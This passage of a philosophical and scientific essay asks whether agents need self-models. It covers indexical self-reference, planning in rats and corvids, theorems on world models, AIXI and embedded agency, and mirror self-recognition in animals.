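Christopher Peacocke went further than Perry and described a conscious subject that doesn't represent itself at all. In *The Mirror of the World* (2014), he calls it a Degree 0 subject. It perceives its surroundings, keeps track of how they change and has needs and desires, but it doesn't represent those needs and desires as its own. In a passage quoted in Schellenberg's *De Se Content and De Hinc Content* (2016), Peacocke describes it absorbing food from the liquid it passes through and releasing chemicals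 when it comes close to a dangerous object. It never moves its body intentionally, and Peacocke holds that a creature able to do so would have to represent itself, though not necessarily with a concept.

So Peacocke's example supports the claim that consciousness doesn't require a self-model. We can learn little from it about intelligence, because the creature can do so few things.

Schellenberg thinks that Peacocke underestimates such creatures. She compares four maps, which mark the subject's position with an unlabelled dot, a dot labelled "Sam", a dot labelled "here" and a dot labelled "me". To reach for a glass, a creature needs to represent the point from which it sees and would move, along with directions such as up and left. A dot labelled "here" is enough for that. The creature is at that point, but it need not think of the point as the place where *it* is.

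This seems right for reaching, though a dot labelled "here" already gives the creature a simple form of self-location, like the "you are here" arrow on a town map. The label "me" becomes useful when the creature has to keep track of relationships. Schellenberg notes that a creature needs "me" to represent others as angry *with it*, rather than with Sam or in general.

### Does François need to know that he is François?

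In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever rejected the idea that thoughts about oneself as oneself have a special role in action. They replied to Perry's point that other terms cannot replace "I" by noting that names cannot always replace each other either. A woman may want to meet the author of a thriller but not her neighbour, because she doesn't know that her neighbour wrote it under a pen name. Since nobody concludes from this that pen names are essential to action, Cappelen and Dever saw no reason to draw that conclusion about "I".

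One important difference, however, is that someone could tell the woman a fact about the world, that her neighbour wrote the thriller, and she would know what to do. Lewis's gods already know all such facts. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, cite this difference as part of their case against treating the two kinds of puzzle as one.

Cappelen and Dever also offered a direct counterexample, in which someone is about to shoot François and he ducks under a table. They gave two explanations of why he ducks.

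| | With "I" | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | I am about to be shot. | François is about to be shot. |
| **Desire** | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| **Belief** | If I duck, I will not be shot. | If François ducks, he will not be shot. |
| **Action** | I duck. | François ducks. |

If François starts from the thought that François is in danger, the explanation with "I" also needs the belief "I am François". Cappelen and Dever hold that the explanation without "I" can be complete.

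The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* reviews the replies. José Luis Bermúdez objects that François could have every belief and desire in the right-hand column and still not duck, because he might not realise that he is François. Ofra Magidor points out that no set of beliefs and desires guarantees an action, since François might also be paralysed. But if he were paralysed, he couldn't duck no matter what he believed. If he had only forgotten his name, telling him who he was would be enough to get him under the table.

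Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre raise a different problem. Suppose a bystander, Anais, shares all the beliefs and desires in the right-hand column, but François ducks and she runs for help. Cappelen and Dever explain the difference by saying that each agent has an inventory of actions he or she can perform, and that an intention leads to action only if it matches an item in the inventory. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's. Torre replies that Anais might have a magical power to make François duck without knowing it. The action would then be in her inventory, but she would be unlikely to perform it.

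In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) explain that they meant the inventory only as a proof of concept. They oppose the claim that action *must* involve thoughts about oneself as oneself, so one possible exception would be enough to refute it. They imagine a god who carries out people's intentions and sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger. They also imagine an absent-minded chief executive whose assistants monitor his brain and bring him a beer whenever he wants one.

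These stories somewhat weaken the claim of logical necessity, but we can learn little from them about practical necessity. The god has to pick out François's body, and the assistants have to find the right executive. Something has to connect thoughts about François to his legs, and in an ordinary creature that connection has to be part of the creature.

It need not be the word "I", though. Ruth Millikan proposed that people have an "active self-name", a name in thought for the person whose body they know how to move directly. Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, develop a similar idea by asking how to design a robot that would behave like the shopper. On their account, a belief counts as being about oneself as oneself because of how it triggers action, and no special first-person quality explains why it does so. When Tarzan says "Tarzan hungry", he uses a name, but the thought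 still leads him to look for food. Molyneux and Teller quote Perry's later view that the first person's function is what matters. Even so, Perry maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that essential indexicals exist in the sense he meant in 1979.

One objection is that deliberation seems to require thinking about oneself. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Inessential Indexical* accepts that people can do many things without thinking about themselves, even work an unfamiliar fax machine. But when Margo weighs her options and decides to play tennis, she seems to intend that *she* play, and it would be odd for her to intend that someone else play. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a possible reply, that the content of her intention is simply *to play tennis*, with no player specified. Only the person who has an intention can carry it out, so Margo may not need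 to represent who will play, just as the villagers did not need to name their village.

This dispute matters less to the question of intelligence than it may appear to, because François has a self-model even in Cappelen and Dever's version of the story. He represents François, predicts what will happen if François ducks, and acts on the prediction, but he doesn't represent François as himself. If Cappelen and Dever are right, agents can act without self-consciousness in the philosopher's sense, but the example doesn't show that they can act without a self-model.

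### Simulating a journey before taking it

François has only one obvious thing to do, but a planner has to compare several possible actions, and may do so by simulating them. Rats appear to do this. Their brains contain place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells for places further along one arm fire in sequence, followed by cells for the other arm, even though the rat hasn't moved. *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* (Hills and Butterfill, 2015) reviews this evidence. The sequences are most common when the rat has little experience of the choice, and they can trace routes the rat has never taken to a known goal.

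An older experiment suggests a possible use for such simulation. In 1949 Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman let rats find food at both ends of a T-shaped maze, one light and one dark. They then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats chose the light end, although they had never been shocked at the dark one. They may have recalled what lay at the end of each arm before choosing, or their fear of the chamber may have spread to anywhere dark.

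Hills and Butterfill argue that a creature that plans by simulation must have a primitive self. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The animal simulates several journeys, each as a connected series of experiences from a moving point of view.
2. Some of what happens in a simulation should change the animal's beliefs and wants, and some should not.
3. The animal must therefore treat simulated journeys differently from its actual one.
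4. To distinguish one's actual point of view from simulated ones is to distinguish oneself from what is not oneself.
5. The animal therefore has a primitive self.

Hills and Butterfill support the second and third steps by considering an animal that simulates by blocking its movements and otherwise carrying on as normal. It imagines walking to a strawberry patch and eating all the strawberries, then falsely records that the strawberries are gone and that it is full. They suggest that, to avoid this, the animal marks off a copy of its present state, runs the simulation on the copy and merges only some of the results. It should keep the information that the left-hand path leads to strawberries, but not that it has eaten them.

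This part of the argument is convincing. People sometimes make the same kind of mistake, such as remembering that they locked a door when they only thought about locking it.

The fourth step is much weaker. All the journeys an animal simulates are its own possible journeys, so it has to distinguish the actual from the possible, but not itself from others. Similarly, when a woman choosing between two flats imagines waking up in each, she is imagining herself, and only has to know that she doesn't live there yet. An animal could tell actual from possible journeys by labelling some of its representations "simulated", with no label for itself.

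The animal might not even need the label, because a switch in its brain could prevent certain memories from forming while a simulation runs. Hills and Butterfill would still say the animal has a primitive self, since they attribute one to any system that makes the distinction, by whatever mechanism, and they expect that robots could have one. But such a switch doesn't represent anything, so this kind of self need not involve a self-model.

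Planning by simulation does require self-models, but for other reasons. A simulated journey is useful only if it starts where the animal is, so a rat with a map of the whole maze has to represent which junction it has reached. Similarly, a simulated leap across a stream is useful only if it reflects how far the animal can jump. The planner therefore needs to represent its own location and, if it has a body, to have at least some model of that body. It doesn't need to think of itself as having a life. The primitive self that Hills and Butterfill describe lasts only as long as the simulation, and it doesn't have to be connected to the self in an earlier simulation.

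### Planning for tomorrow's breakfast

Choosing an arm of a maze takes seconds, but when people plan for tomorrow, they often imagine themselves in a particular situation. This draws on the autobiographical self, and some patients with brain damage cannot do it. Researchers have looked for similar planning in birds of the crow family.

Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues (2007) studied western scrub-jays, which store food and come back for it later. For six days, each jay spent the early morning in one of two compartments, only one of which ever contained breakfast. The breakfast was powdered pine nuts, which the jays could not store. One evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds whole pine nuts and let them into both compartments. The jays stored about three times as many nuts in the compartment without breakfast as in the other.

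The birds might have put food wherever they had felt hungry, without anticipating the morning. So a second experiment provided breakfast in both compartments, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the jays could store both foods, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble compartment and kibble in the peanut compartment, as if to make breakfast more varied.

Jays evolved to store food, so Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) tested ravens on tasks unrelated to storing food. Five captive ravens learned to drop a stone into a box to release a piece of food. The researchers later took the box away and offered each raven a tray holding the stone and some useless objects. They returned the box 15 minutes after the raven chose. In about four out of five trials, the ravens picked the stone and later used it. They did about as well when they had to pick a bottle cap they could later trade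 with a person for food. When the delay was 17 hours, they succeeded nearly nine times out of ten. They also tended to prefer the useful object to a smaller piece of food they could eat immediately.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf (2017) objected that the ravens had learned during training that the stone went with food, and so could have picked it without considering the future. Osvath and Kabadayi rejected this criticism in "Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly" (2018).

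Johan Lind (2018) then showed that the objection could work in detail. He simulated the raven experiments with a learning model that has no representation of the future. The model relies on conditioned reinforcement, in which something that repeatedly leads to food becomes rewarding itself. In a simple version, each successful use of the stone raises its value by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the value of the food,

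V ← V + α(R − V),

where V is the value of the stone, R is the value of the food and α is the fraction. If V starts at zero and α is 0.1, then after 20 successful uses the stone is worth 88% as much as the food. A raven with such values would pick the stone over a useless object after 15 minutes or 17 hours, because the value doesn't depend on when the box will return. It would also pass up a piece of food that was worth less. Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in the ravens' choices.

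A better test gives the animal several objects that have all led to food, only one of which will be useful next time. Markus Boeckle and colleagues (2020) ran this test with New Caledonian crows. A crow saw one of two devices, chose from five objects five minutes later and got access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows chose the right tool for the device they had seen and ignored the tool that worked on the other one. Their choices depended on which task was coming, so a single learned value for each tool cannot explain them. But a crow could still have learned a rule, such as "after seeing this device, take the stick", so the experiment doesn't show that the crows imagined using the tool.

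The evidence from jays has become less clear. Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues (2021) compared two explanations for why birds store food where it will be scarce. Birds might recall particular mornings and use them to predict the next one, or they might tend to store each food where they have found less of it. The researchers designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations and ran it twice with Eurasian jays. The birds spread their food evenly, which neither explanation predicted. Johanni Brea, Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner (2023) then built a model that learns by association and cannot imagine the future. It reproduced the results of 28 experiments with food-storing birds.

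Even if the scrub-jays did anticipate the morning, they may not have represented themselves in it. A jay that expects an empty compartment at dawn has to represent the compartment, the food and perhaps the hunger. The bird that will be hungry is always the one storing the nuts, so the jay need not represent whose hunger it will be. It would need to if it had to provide for several birds, including itself, that woke up in different compartments and liked different foods.

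## Do theorems about general agents show that a self-model is necessary?

A proof could cover every possible intelligence, including machines nobody has built, whereas experiments on jays and ravens show how those birds choose. Researchers have proved several theorems that link success at a task to having a model. Most concern a world model, an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions. Their relevance to self-models depends on how much of the agent a world model has to include.

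### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator keeps something within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as a model if its states corresponded to the system's states, perhaps in less detail. They concluded that engineers should always begin by building a model.

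However, Conant and Ashby proved only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same conditions in the same way. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the theorem therefore covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Suppose a greenhouse heater has five settings, and settings 4 and 5 work equally well on cold days. A controller that tosses a coin between them is as good as one that always picks 4, but it is more complicated, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator the theorem does cover might respond to all conditions in the same way. If setting 3 were best in any weather, a controller that always picked 3 would count as a model of the weather.

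Control engineers developed a related idea, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller can fully cancel a recurring disturbance only if some part of the controller reproduces the disturbance. An autopilot that cancels the effect of regular waves on a ship would need a part that oscillates in time with them. Proofs of the principle also need strong assumptions. One recent version assumes that the controller observes the whole system it controls, which no animal can do.

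Virgo and colleagues avoided these assumptions by changing what counts as a model. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute while its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute while it is off. The heater switches off at 22°C and on again at 19°C. While it is on, the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, so an observer can treat "on" as the heater's belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. The observer can likewise treat "off" as the belief that the room is at 20, 21 or 22 degrees, and each switch as a revision of that belief after a new reading.

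Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator in this way, at least in a world without chance, even if its sensors detect only part of the environment. But the beliefs the observer attributes to it may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one state, so its attributed belief that the door is somewhere acceptable never changes. Since the theorem applies even to a doorstop, it can't establish that a regulator contains anything more elaborate than a doorstop does.

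The theorem also applies to a lizard that keeps its temperature steady by moving between sun and shade. Even then, the beliefs that the theorem attributes to the lizard are about its environment, which may include its position. So an animal can regulate itself without a model of its own internal state, in this sense of "model".

### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees the current one. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action taken in one state leads to another never changes. Given the same goal and history of events, the agent always chooses the same action.

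The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build harder goals by putting simple ones in sequence or joining sequences with "or". For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger, or do the same with the rooms in the opposite order. This goal has a depth of 3 because each sequence has three parts.

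The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time.

Suppose a robot of this kind works in a corridor of five squares. When it tries to step right from the middle square, it succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise stays put. A questioner who doesn't know this figure can find it by offering the robot a series of bets. In each bet, the robot must make ten attempts to step right from the middle, going back after each success. It signals its bet with its first move, which is right for at most k successes and left for more than k. It starts at the left end, so this move isn't one of the ten attempts.

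| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | More than 7 |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | At most 8 |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | At most 9 |

A perfect robot changes its bet when k reaches 8, so the questioner estimates the probability of a successful step as 8/10. The questioner needs only the robot's first move for each goal and never has to look at the corridor, so the information must come from the robot.

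A less capable robot gives a less precise answer. With δ = 0.5, it could still bet on more than 8 successes, because 38% is over half of 62%, and the estimate might then be 0.9. Richens and colleagues proved that the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where p is the true probability, p̂ is the estimate and n is the depth of the goals. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because the goal includes the first move and then two parts for each attempt. For a perfect robot in the corridor, the error is at most 0.13 with ten attempts and 0.04 with a hundred.

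The same method works for every action in every state. An agent that can pursue long enough sequences of goals must therefore encode an accurate world model, however its designers built or trained it. The model may still leave out rare events. If a step has a one in a thousand chance of breaking something, the error bound for a hundred attempts is about three times that chance, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

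An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that the action will work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover these probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tested agents that broke the theorem's main condition by failing completely at some goals, though they did well on average. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging for applying the theorem to animals, which also fail at some goals, but the environment was very small.

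*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. These agents must have δ below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite bets always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose a perfect robot in the corridor can bet either on seven successful steps in a row or on one failure in a single attempt. It bets on the successes, which have a 21% chance against 20% for the failure. If the choice is between eight successes in a row and one failure, it bets on the failure. These two choices alone place the probability of success between about 0.797 and 0.812.

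His most surprising extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in. If every square looks the same to a robot, it can still wander at random until it has made its ten attempts, because the goal has no time limit. It only has to make the right bet at the start, and it may win without ever knowing it. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might fail if delays were penalized. It does fail if the goals concern only what the robot can observe, because a robot that sees the same thing everywhere then doesn't need the probabilities.

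### What the recovered model leaves out

The 80% figure describes what happens when the robot tries to step right. A world model of this kind always includes the effects of the agent's actions, because it gives the probability of each possible next state for each action. So, like an animal's forward model, it serves some of the functions of a bodily self-model. But it doesn't separate the body from its surroundings. The figure would be the same whether the robot slipped one time in five because its wheels were worn or because the floor was wet.

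The theorem doesn't show that an agent must work out its own location either. In the original version, the agent sees which state it is in. In Cifuentes's version, an agent can encode an accurate model of the corridor without knowing which square it is on, much as Lewis's two gods know everything about their world except which god they are.

The recovered model also contains nothing about how the agent chooses. Although Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices, it can't predict which way the robot will step next, what the robot will remember or how confident it will be. They also stress that they prove only that the agent encodes a world model, not that it uses the model to plan.

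The states could include facts about the agent, such as its battery charge. By the same proof, a robot that reliably achieved goals involving its battery would have to encode how quickly each action drained it. That would be a more substantial bodily self-model. Yet the robot could store these facts just as it stores facts about doors and lifts, with nothing to mark the battery as its own. The theorem therefore supports the claim that general agents must encode information about how their actions affect whatever their goals concern. It gives no reason to expect metacognition, a self-concept or an autobiographical self.

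### AIXI, an intelligence outside its world

An agent with unlimited computing power can be very general while leaving its own thinking out of its world model altogether. Marcus Hutter described such an agent, called AIXI, in 2000. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives more weight to shorter programs. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule in full, which in simplified notation is

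aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here aₖ is the action at step k, the r's are rewards up to the last step m, and the final sum is over the programs that fit the history in question. The alternating "max" and "Σ" mean that AIXI plans to take the best action at each future step, averaging over everything it might observe in between.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all these programs, but it won't necessarily do well in each one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that an agent must sometimes act at random to be guaranteed to eventually get close to the best possible performance in every environment. Even so, AIXI can learn to handle an enormous range of problems.

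Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and nothing in it can alter his brain. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same materials as the rest of it.

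AIXI cannot represent its own computation, because every program it considers is one that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI. If AIXI controlled a robot, it could learn how long the robot's arm was and how the arm moved, since these affect its observations. It could also learn that the robot had a metal box in its chest, but it could not consider the hypothesis that its own reasoning was taking place inside the box. If someone drilled into the box, AIXI would still plan as though it would keep choosing the best actions.

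AIXI can represent its own death in a limited sense. Some of the programs it considers stop producing observations, so the probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. For example, if the only possible observations are a red light, with probability 0.6, and a green light, with probability 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will never observe anything again.

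This is a very limited representation of death. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent of this type treats death exactly like a state in which it receives zero reward for ever. In their analysis, a version of AIXI that already knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they range from −1 to 0, makes it seek death, because zero is then the highest possible reward.

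Surviving also makes AIXI more confident that it is safe, even when it isn't. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two programs, one in which it has a 10% chance of dying at every step and one in which it has no chance of dying. After surviving 50 steps, it assigns a probability of about 99.5% to the safe program, because the chance of surviving that long in the dangerous one is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. It would assign the same probability if the danger were real, since it can learn only while it is alive. Martin and colleagues proved that, for the events AIXI actually experiences, its estimate of its risk of death tends towards zero whatever the true risk. It may still expect to die if it does something it has never tried.

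A person who had survived 50 risky climbs could make the same mistake. But people also see other climbers fall and know that they are climbers themselves, so they can use this self-concept to correct the mistake. AIXI could consider a program in which its observations end when its robot is crushed, as other robots' observations do, but its own history could never confirm that prediction.

AIXI is thus a counterexample to the claim that a general intelligence must, as a matter of logic, model its own thinking. It learns, so nobody has to work out the right actions for it in advance, as they would for the giant table of actions. But neither example shows that a real creature could be generally intelligent without modeling its own thinking.

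### Adding the agent to its own predictions

The most direct way to treat AIXI as part of its world is to have it predict its actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

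Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that shows the agent its own last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain of this rule, because it favours hypotheses that predict its actions well even if they are worse at predicting the environment. No computer could generate the sequences in the proof, and joint AIXI might never produce them either, so the failure may not occur in practice. Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to 1 removes the failure in every environment that doesn't involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter expect that this won't work in environments that do, but the question is open.

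Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, has separate models of the environment and of its own behaviour. It considers each possible next action, predicts how it would behave afterwards and chooses the action with the best predicted result, without searching through plans. A chess player does something similar if she compares two moves by imagining how she would normally play on from each. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is like this, since people make plans without knowing what they will eventually do.

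The original proof that Self-AIXI performs well needed strong assumptions. Kim and Lee replaced it with a proof for a version that occasionally acts at random. In the long run, this version comes arbitrarily close to the best possible performance if the possibilities it considers include the true environment and its own behaviour.

Random actions also help with a problem that self-knowledge can cause. An agent could estimate how likely an action is to lead to a result by taking the probability that it does the action and gets the result, then dividing by the probability that it does the action. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that can take either $5 or $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is zero, and the calculation becomes 0/0. The agent then has no way to discover that it should take the $10. A small chance of acting randomly keeps that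 probability above zero, so the agent can still do the calculation.

Self-AIXI predicts its own behaviour but treats that behaviour as independent of its environment, so it doesn't represent itself as part of its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents consider whole universes, each containing the agent and its environment, and predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent can then treat its own behaviour as evidence about similar agents.

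Suppose such an agent plays a game with a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. But if it thinks the copy has a 90% chance of making the same choice, it expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

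These agents face an infinite regress, since each must predict an agent that is predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Their agents learn to predict each other correctly with it. This is the clearest case in the theory of an agent gaining something from representing itself as one part of the world. But the gain comes from the presence of similar agents, and an agent alone in its environment would have no copies to cooperate with.

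### Finite animals

AIXI doesn't need to predict its own behaviour because it can examine every possible future. An animal with three options at each step would face about 3.5 billion sequences of actions within 20 steps, so it needs a shortcut. Self-prediction is one, but Kim and Lee describe another. Their agent, AIQI, has no separate model of its environment or of itself. It learns to predict how much reward will follow each action, given how it tends to behave, and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. It has the same kind of guarantee as their version of Self-AIXI. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, because AIQI pursues a single kind of reward and their theorem is about agents that can take on many goals. Lind's simulated ravens used a much simpler version of the same shortcut when they picked the stone for its learned value.

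Real animals also cannot model themselves completely. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a complete self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else. The theorems give little guidance about which parts of itself an animal needs to model.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help explain how world models evolved. An animal that had to succeed without practice, perhaps because failure could kill it, would need to know how its actions affected the world. But their proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out death. Animals can also avoid fatal mistakes without representing them. For example, a newborn animal may back away from a cliff edge only because it inherited the tendency to do so.

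The theorem also assumes that probabilities never change, whereas animals grow, tire and get hurt. Suppose a robot has learned how often it slips on each of 20 kinds of floor. If its wheels wear down, all 20 estimates become wrong. A robot that stored the condition of its wheels separately could correct that one estimate and work out the rest. Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Nobody seems to have applied that theorem to changes in an agent's own body. If it does apply, it would be a better argument for a bodily self-model in animals than any theorem about unchanging worlds, because the animal would have to distinguish changes in its body from changes in the ground.

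## What does recognising oneself in a mirror show?

An animal could keep track of changes in its own body without being able to recognise that body from the outside. People can do both. A man who notices ink on a face reflected in a shop window wipes his own cheek because he realises the face is his. For more than fifty years, researchers have used mirrors to test whether other animals can make the same connection, which they call mirror self-recognition. Many have treated it as the best available evidence of self-awareness.

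### Gallup's chimpanzees

In *Chimpanzees: Self-Recognition* (1970), the psychologist Gordon Gallup described giving four wild-born chimpanzees a mirror. At first they displayed at their reflections as if at strangers. After a few days they mostly stopped, and began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see.

Gallup was convinced that the chimpanzees recognised themselves but doubted that his descriptions would convince anyone else. He therefore anaesthetised them and painted a red dye, which they could neither feel nor smell, on one brow ridge and the tip of the opposite ear. After they woke, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it, and the count was far higher with the mirror. Two marked chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror did not inspect their marks in 30 minutes in front of one. The monkeys he tested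 failed. Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* quotes his conclusion that this was "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form".

A good mark test has to exclude other reasons for touching the mark. The animal may feel it, so experimenters also apply a transparent "sham" mark in the same way. It may often touch that spot anyway, so they count touches without a mirror. It may touch itself whenever it sees a marked animal, so they can show it a marked companion through glass. An animal that ignores the mark may not care about marks, so they should also put one where the animal can see it without a mirror. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) adds in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that experimenters should not train the animal beforehand, least of all to touch marks.

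The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubted even the chimpanzee results. She suspected that the animals touched their faces more in the later stage, with the mirror, because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Gallup replied that most of the touches came soon after the mirror returned, and that chimpanzees had also passed when tested several hours after the injection.

### Which species pass?

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, collected pass rates for the main candidates.

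| Animal | Individuals that passed | Reasons for confidence or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | About 40% of 97 | Several laboratories agree |
| Orangutans | 50% of 6 | More than one study agrees, but few animals |
| Gorillas | About 30% of 15 | Most studies find nothing |
| Bottlenose dolphins | All 4 | Researchers dispute what counts as a pass |
| Asian elephants | 1 of 3 | An earlier study found nothing |
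| Magpies | 2 of 5 | A later replication failed |

Some researchers also think that bonobos, horses and Indian house crows recognise themselves in mirrors. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*, accept the evidence only for humans and some great apes. They ask that repeated studies, preferably in different laboratories, give positive results, that a reasonable number of individuals pass, and that further experiments rule out other explanations.

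Even chimpanzees do not succeed consistently. In *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*, Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025) gave small handheld mirrors to two groups in a Dutch zoo. Only 2 of 15 chimpanzees clearly used them to inspect themselves, and none of 11 gorillas did. The gorillas held the mirrors right up to their faces, which counts against the common explanation that gorillas fail because they avoid eye contact.

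Dolphins can't touch a mark on their heads, so experimenters have to judge whether the dolphins are looking at it. In *Through the looking glass*, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022) made this easier by drawing a circle round each eye. In some sessions one circle was yellow and the other transparent, so a dolphin had to choose which side to turn towards the mirror. Three of the four dolphins spent longer at the mirror when they had a yellow circle. The males tended to swim anticlockwise, which turned their right eyes towards the mirror, but the bias reversed when the left circle was yellow. The fourth dolphin turned his yellow side towards the water's surface, which also reflects. When two of the dolphins could watch each other through a net, neither looked longer at a companion with a yellow circle.

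The evidence for beluga whales is weaker. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed films their team had made of four whales at the New York Aquarium in 2001. Only two whales took much interest in the mirror, and trainers marked those two with black lipstick. Maris passed none of her 15 tests. Her mother, Natasha, passed one of 13, when she repeatedly turned the mark behind her right ear towards the mirror. She never did this with a sham mark. The marked area faced the mirror for 85% of her time there, compared with 35% before the marking. However, she had already favoured her right eye in earlier mirror sessions, and a single success in so many tests could be luck.

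A large study of wild baboons found a much clearer failure. In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) shone a laser pointer on chacma baboons in Namibia. The baboons touched the spot in 64% of tests when it was on a hand or foot, so lack of interest in laser spots can't explain what happened with the mirror. Baboons looking into a mirror touched a spot on their cheek or ear in only one of 135 tests on 51 animals, about the same rate as without a mirror. However, the researchers did not check whether the spot was visible in the mirror from every angle.

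### A fish that scrapes its throat

The cleaner wrasse, a reef fish less than 15 centimetres long that eats parasites off larger fish, is a surprising candidate for self-recognition. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) put ten wrasse in tanks with mirrors. Seven attacked their reflections at first. Over the next few days the attacks gave way to odd behaviour, such as swimming upside down towards the mirror. The researchers compared this with the movements apes make when they seem to be checking whether a reflection copies them.

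They then injected a small brown mark, resembling a parasite, under the throat skin of four fish. A wrasse cannot see or touch its throat, but it can scrape it against sand or rock, as fish do to remove parasites. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None did when the mark was transparent or when a sheet covered the mirror.

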